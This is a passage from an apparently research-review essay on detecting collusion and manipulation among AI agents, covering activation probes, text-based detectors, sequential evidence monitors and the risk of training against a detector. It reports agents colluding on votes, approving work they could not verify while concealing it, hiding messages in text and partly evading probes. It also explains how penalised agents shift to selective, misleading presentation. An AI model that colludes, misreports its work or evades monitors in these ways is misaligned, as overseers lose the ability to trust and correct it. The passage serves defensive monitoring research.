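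The table shows how often alarms would be right if 1 per cent of groups were colluding and the false-alarm rate were 1 per cent. All the figures except those in the second row come from Mohsin and Rahman's committee task.

| Detector | Colluding groups caught | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained in the published way | 6% | 6% |
| Rose and colleagues' best method on new tasks | 38% | 28% |
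| Best language model reading the public discussion | 25% | 20% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 45% | 31% |
| Probe that mostly recognises the instruction | 86% | 46% |

Text-based detectors do badly here mainly because there is little to read. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued for the bad option in public before the vote. The probe in the last row could still be useful where a developer can't see the instruction, such as when an attacker has slipped it into one agent's input. It also responded when Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal into the agents' weights and removed every instruction, though it gave many false alarms at its old threshold.

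Rose and colleagues studied collusion that nobody had instructed, in pairs of agents that had to check each other's work but, because of a bug, couldn't send enough of it to do so. Agents approved work they had not been able to verify in 229 of 480 rounds, and said so in only 2. The probes transferred only partly to such cases. On other episodes from the same kind of set-up, where the agents colluded openly, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a word-counting classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89.

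*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) looks for collusion without labelled examples, by searching for concepts that two agents share more strongly with each other than with the rest. Comparing each pair with the others makes a change in one pair easier to see than averaging over all pairs. Four agents form six pairs, so a rise of 0.3 in one pair's similarity raises the average by only 0.05, which ordinary agreement about the task could easily hide.

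All of these methods require access to an agent's activations, so a company can use them on its own agents but not on someone else's agent that its agents are bargaining with.

### Influence that builds up slowly

A shaper may influence its target through moves that look normal individually. ShapeLLM's shaper first rewarded cooperation and later withdrew most of its own cooperation. Checking each round separately would have revealed only ordinary play in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the target's policy changed.

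Researchers could detect influence-seeking by saving copies of the target as it learns and testing each copy against the same fixed partners. If later copies are more willing to cooperate with partners that always defect, the target has learned something that lowers its reward. Researchers should also train a second target with a partner whose policy stays fixed, because a naive learner might develop bad habits by itself. Lee and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they tested DUOS with a frozen policy.

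An outsider that can see only the exchanges has to add up weak evidence. Rose and colleagues describe how to do this without also accumulating false alarms. Suppose each exchange in a long relationship is 1.2 times as likely if one agent is manipulating the other as if both are honest. One such exchange is almost no evidence of manipulation, but after 26 of them the combined ratio is 1.2²⁶, or about 114. A monitor that raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 100 will wrongly accuse at most 1 per cent of honest pairs, however long it watches them.

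This guarantee depends on an accurate model of how honest agents behave, which nobody has for open-ended negotiation. Rose and colleagues also note that no single rule works best for every pattern of influence. Adding up the evidence works well for steady, weak influence, while taking the highest score so far works well for an agent that is honest for months and then tells one large lie. They left large-scale tests of these sequential methods to later work.

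### Training against a detector

A developer with a working detector will be tempted to penalise agents whenever it raises an alarm. This could teach the agents to stop manipulating, or to manipulate in ways the detector doesn't catch. Suppose an agent can choose between three strategies and loses 10 points for each alarm.

| Strategy | Gain before penalties | Chance of an alarm | Average reward |
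|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a rival quote | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Present only the facts that help | 6 | 20% | 4 |
| Deal openly | 3 | 5% | 2.5 |

With the penalty, the agent learns to mislead by selective presentation instead of lying. Alarms fall from 90 to 20 per cent, and the developer may conclude that the training worked. A penalty above 20 points would make honesty the agent's best choice, but only as long as the detector flags selective presentation more often than honesty. If the agent finds a way to mislead that causes no more alarms than honesty does, no penalty will be large enough to make it choose honesty.

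Some evidence supports this concern, although little of it comes from agents that manipulate each other. Rose and colleagues cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues and by Korbak and colleagues as showing that monitoring a model's written reasoning becomes fragile when training puts pressure on it. They also cite a 2024 study by Mathew and colleagues, in which flawed training incentives led models to hide messages in ordinary text, and rewording the text did not always stop them.

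Probes may be harder to evade than transcript readers, because an agent can control its words more easily than its activations. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was examining their internal states, the probe caught 71 per cent of collusion attempts, down from 87 per cent. When they also told colluders to evade it, it caught 55 per cent. Most of the loss came from a general drop in the probe's scores, and resetting the threshold recovered much of it. Mohsin and Rahman only instructed agents to evade the probe and did not train any against it, which would be a much harder test.

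### What a convincing result would look like

A convincing test would use agents that learned to influence others because it increased their reward, not because a prompt told them to. For example, two companies' agents could bargain repeatedly, each trained only on its own profit. Researchers would keep full records so they could check every claim afterwards. They could also rerun an exchange with an honest agent in place of the influencer to see what the target lost. The detector would have to produce its result before the deal closed, because detection can be easy afterwards. Mohsin and Rahman found that once a vote is over, a rule that simply looks for votes for the bad option reaches an AUROC of 0.99.

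The honest examples should be difficult ones, including tough bargainers that tell the truth, agents that openly state what they want, and agents that were told to manipulate and refused. The detector should also beat a crude baseline. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, message length, speaking order and similar details were enough to separate colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88.

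Researchers should report what share of manipulative exchanges the detector catches at a fixed, very low false-alarm rate, on tasks and models it has not seen. If 1 per cent of exchanges are manipulative and the detector catches 45 per cent of them, it must flag fewer than 0.45 per cent of honest exchanges for most of its alarms to be right. Measuring such a low rate takes thousands of honest exchanges. Mohsin and Rahman used 3,894 to estimate performance at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, which allows only about four false alarms.

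Finally, researchers should train the agents against one detector, judge them with another that was not used in training, and keep measuring what the targets lose. If alarms and losses both fall, the agents have probably stopped manipulating, but if only alarms fall, they have learned to hide it.
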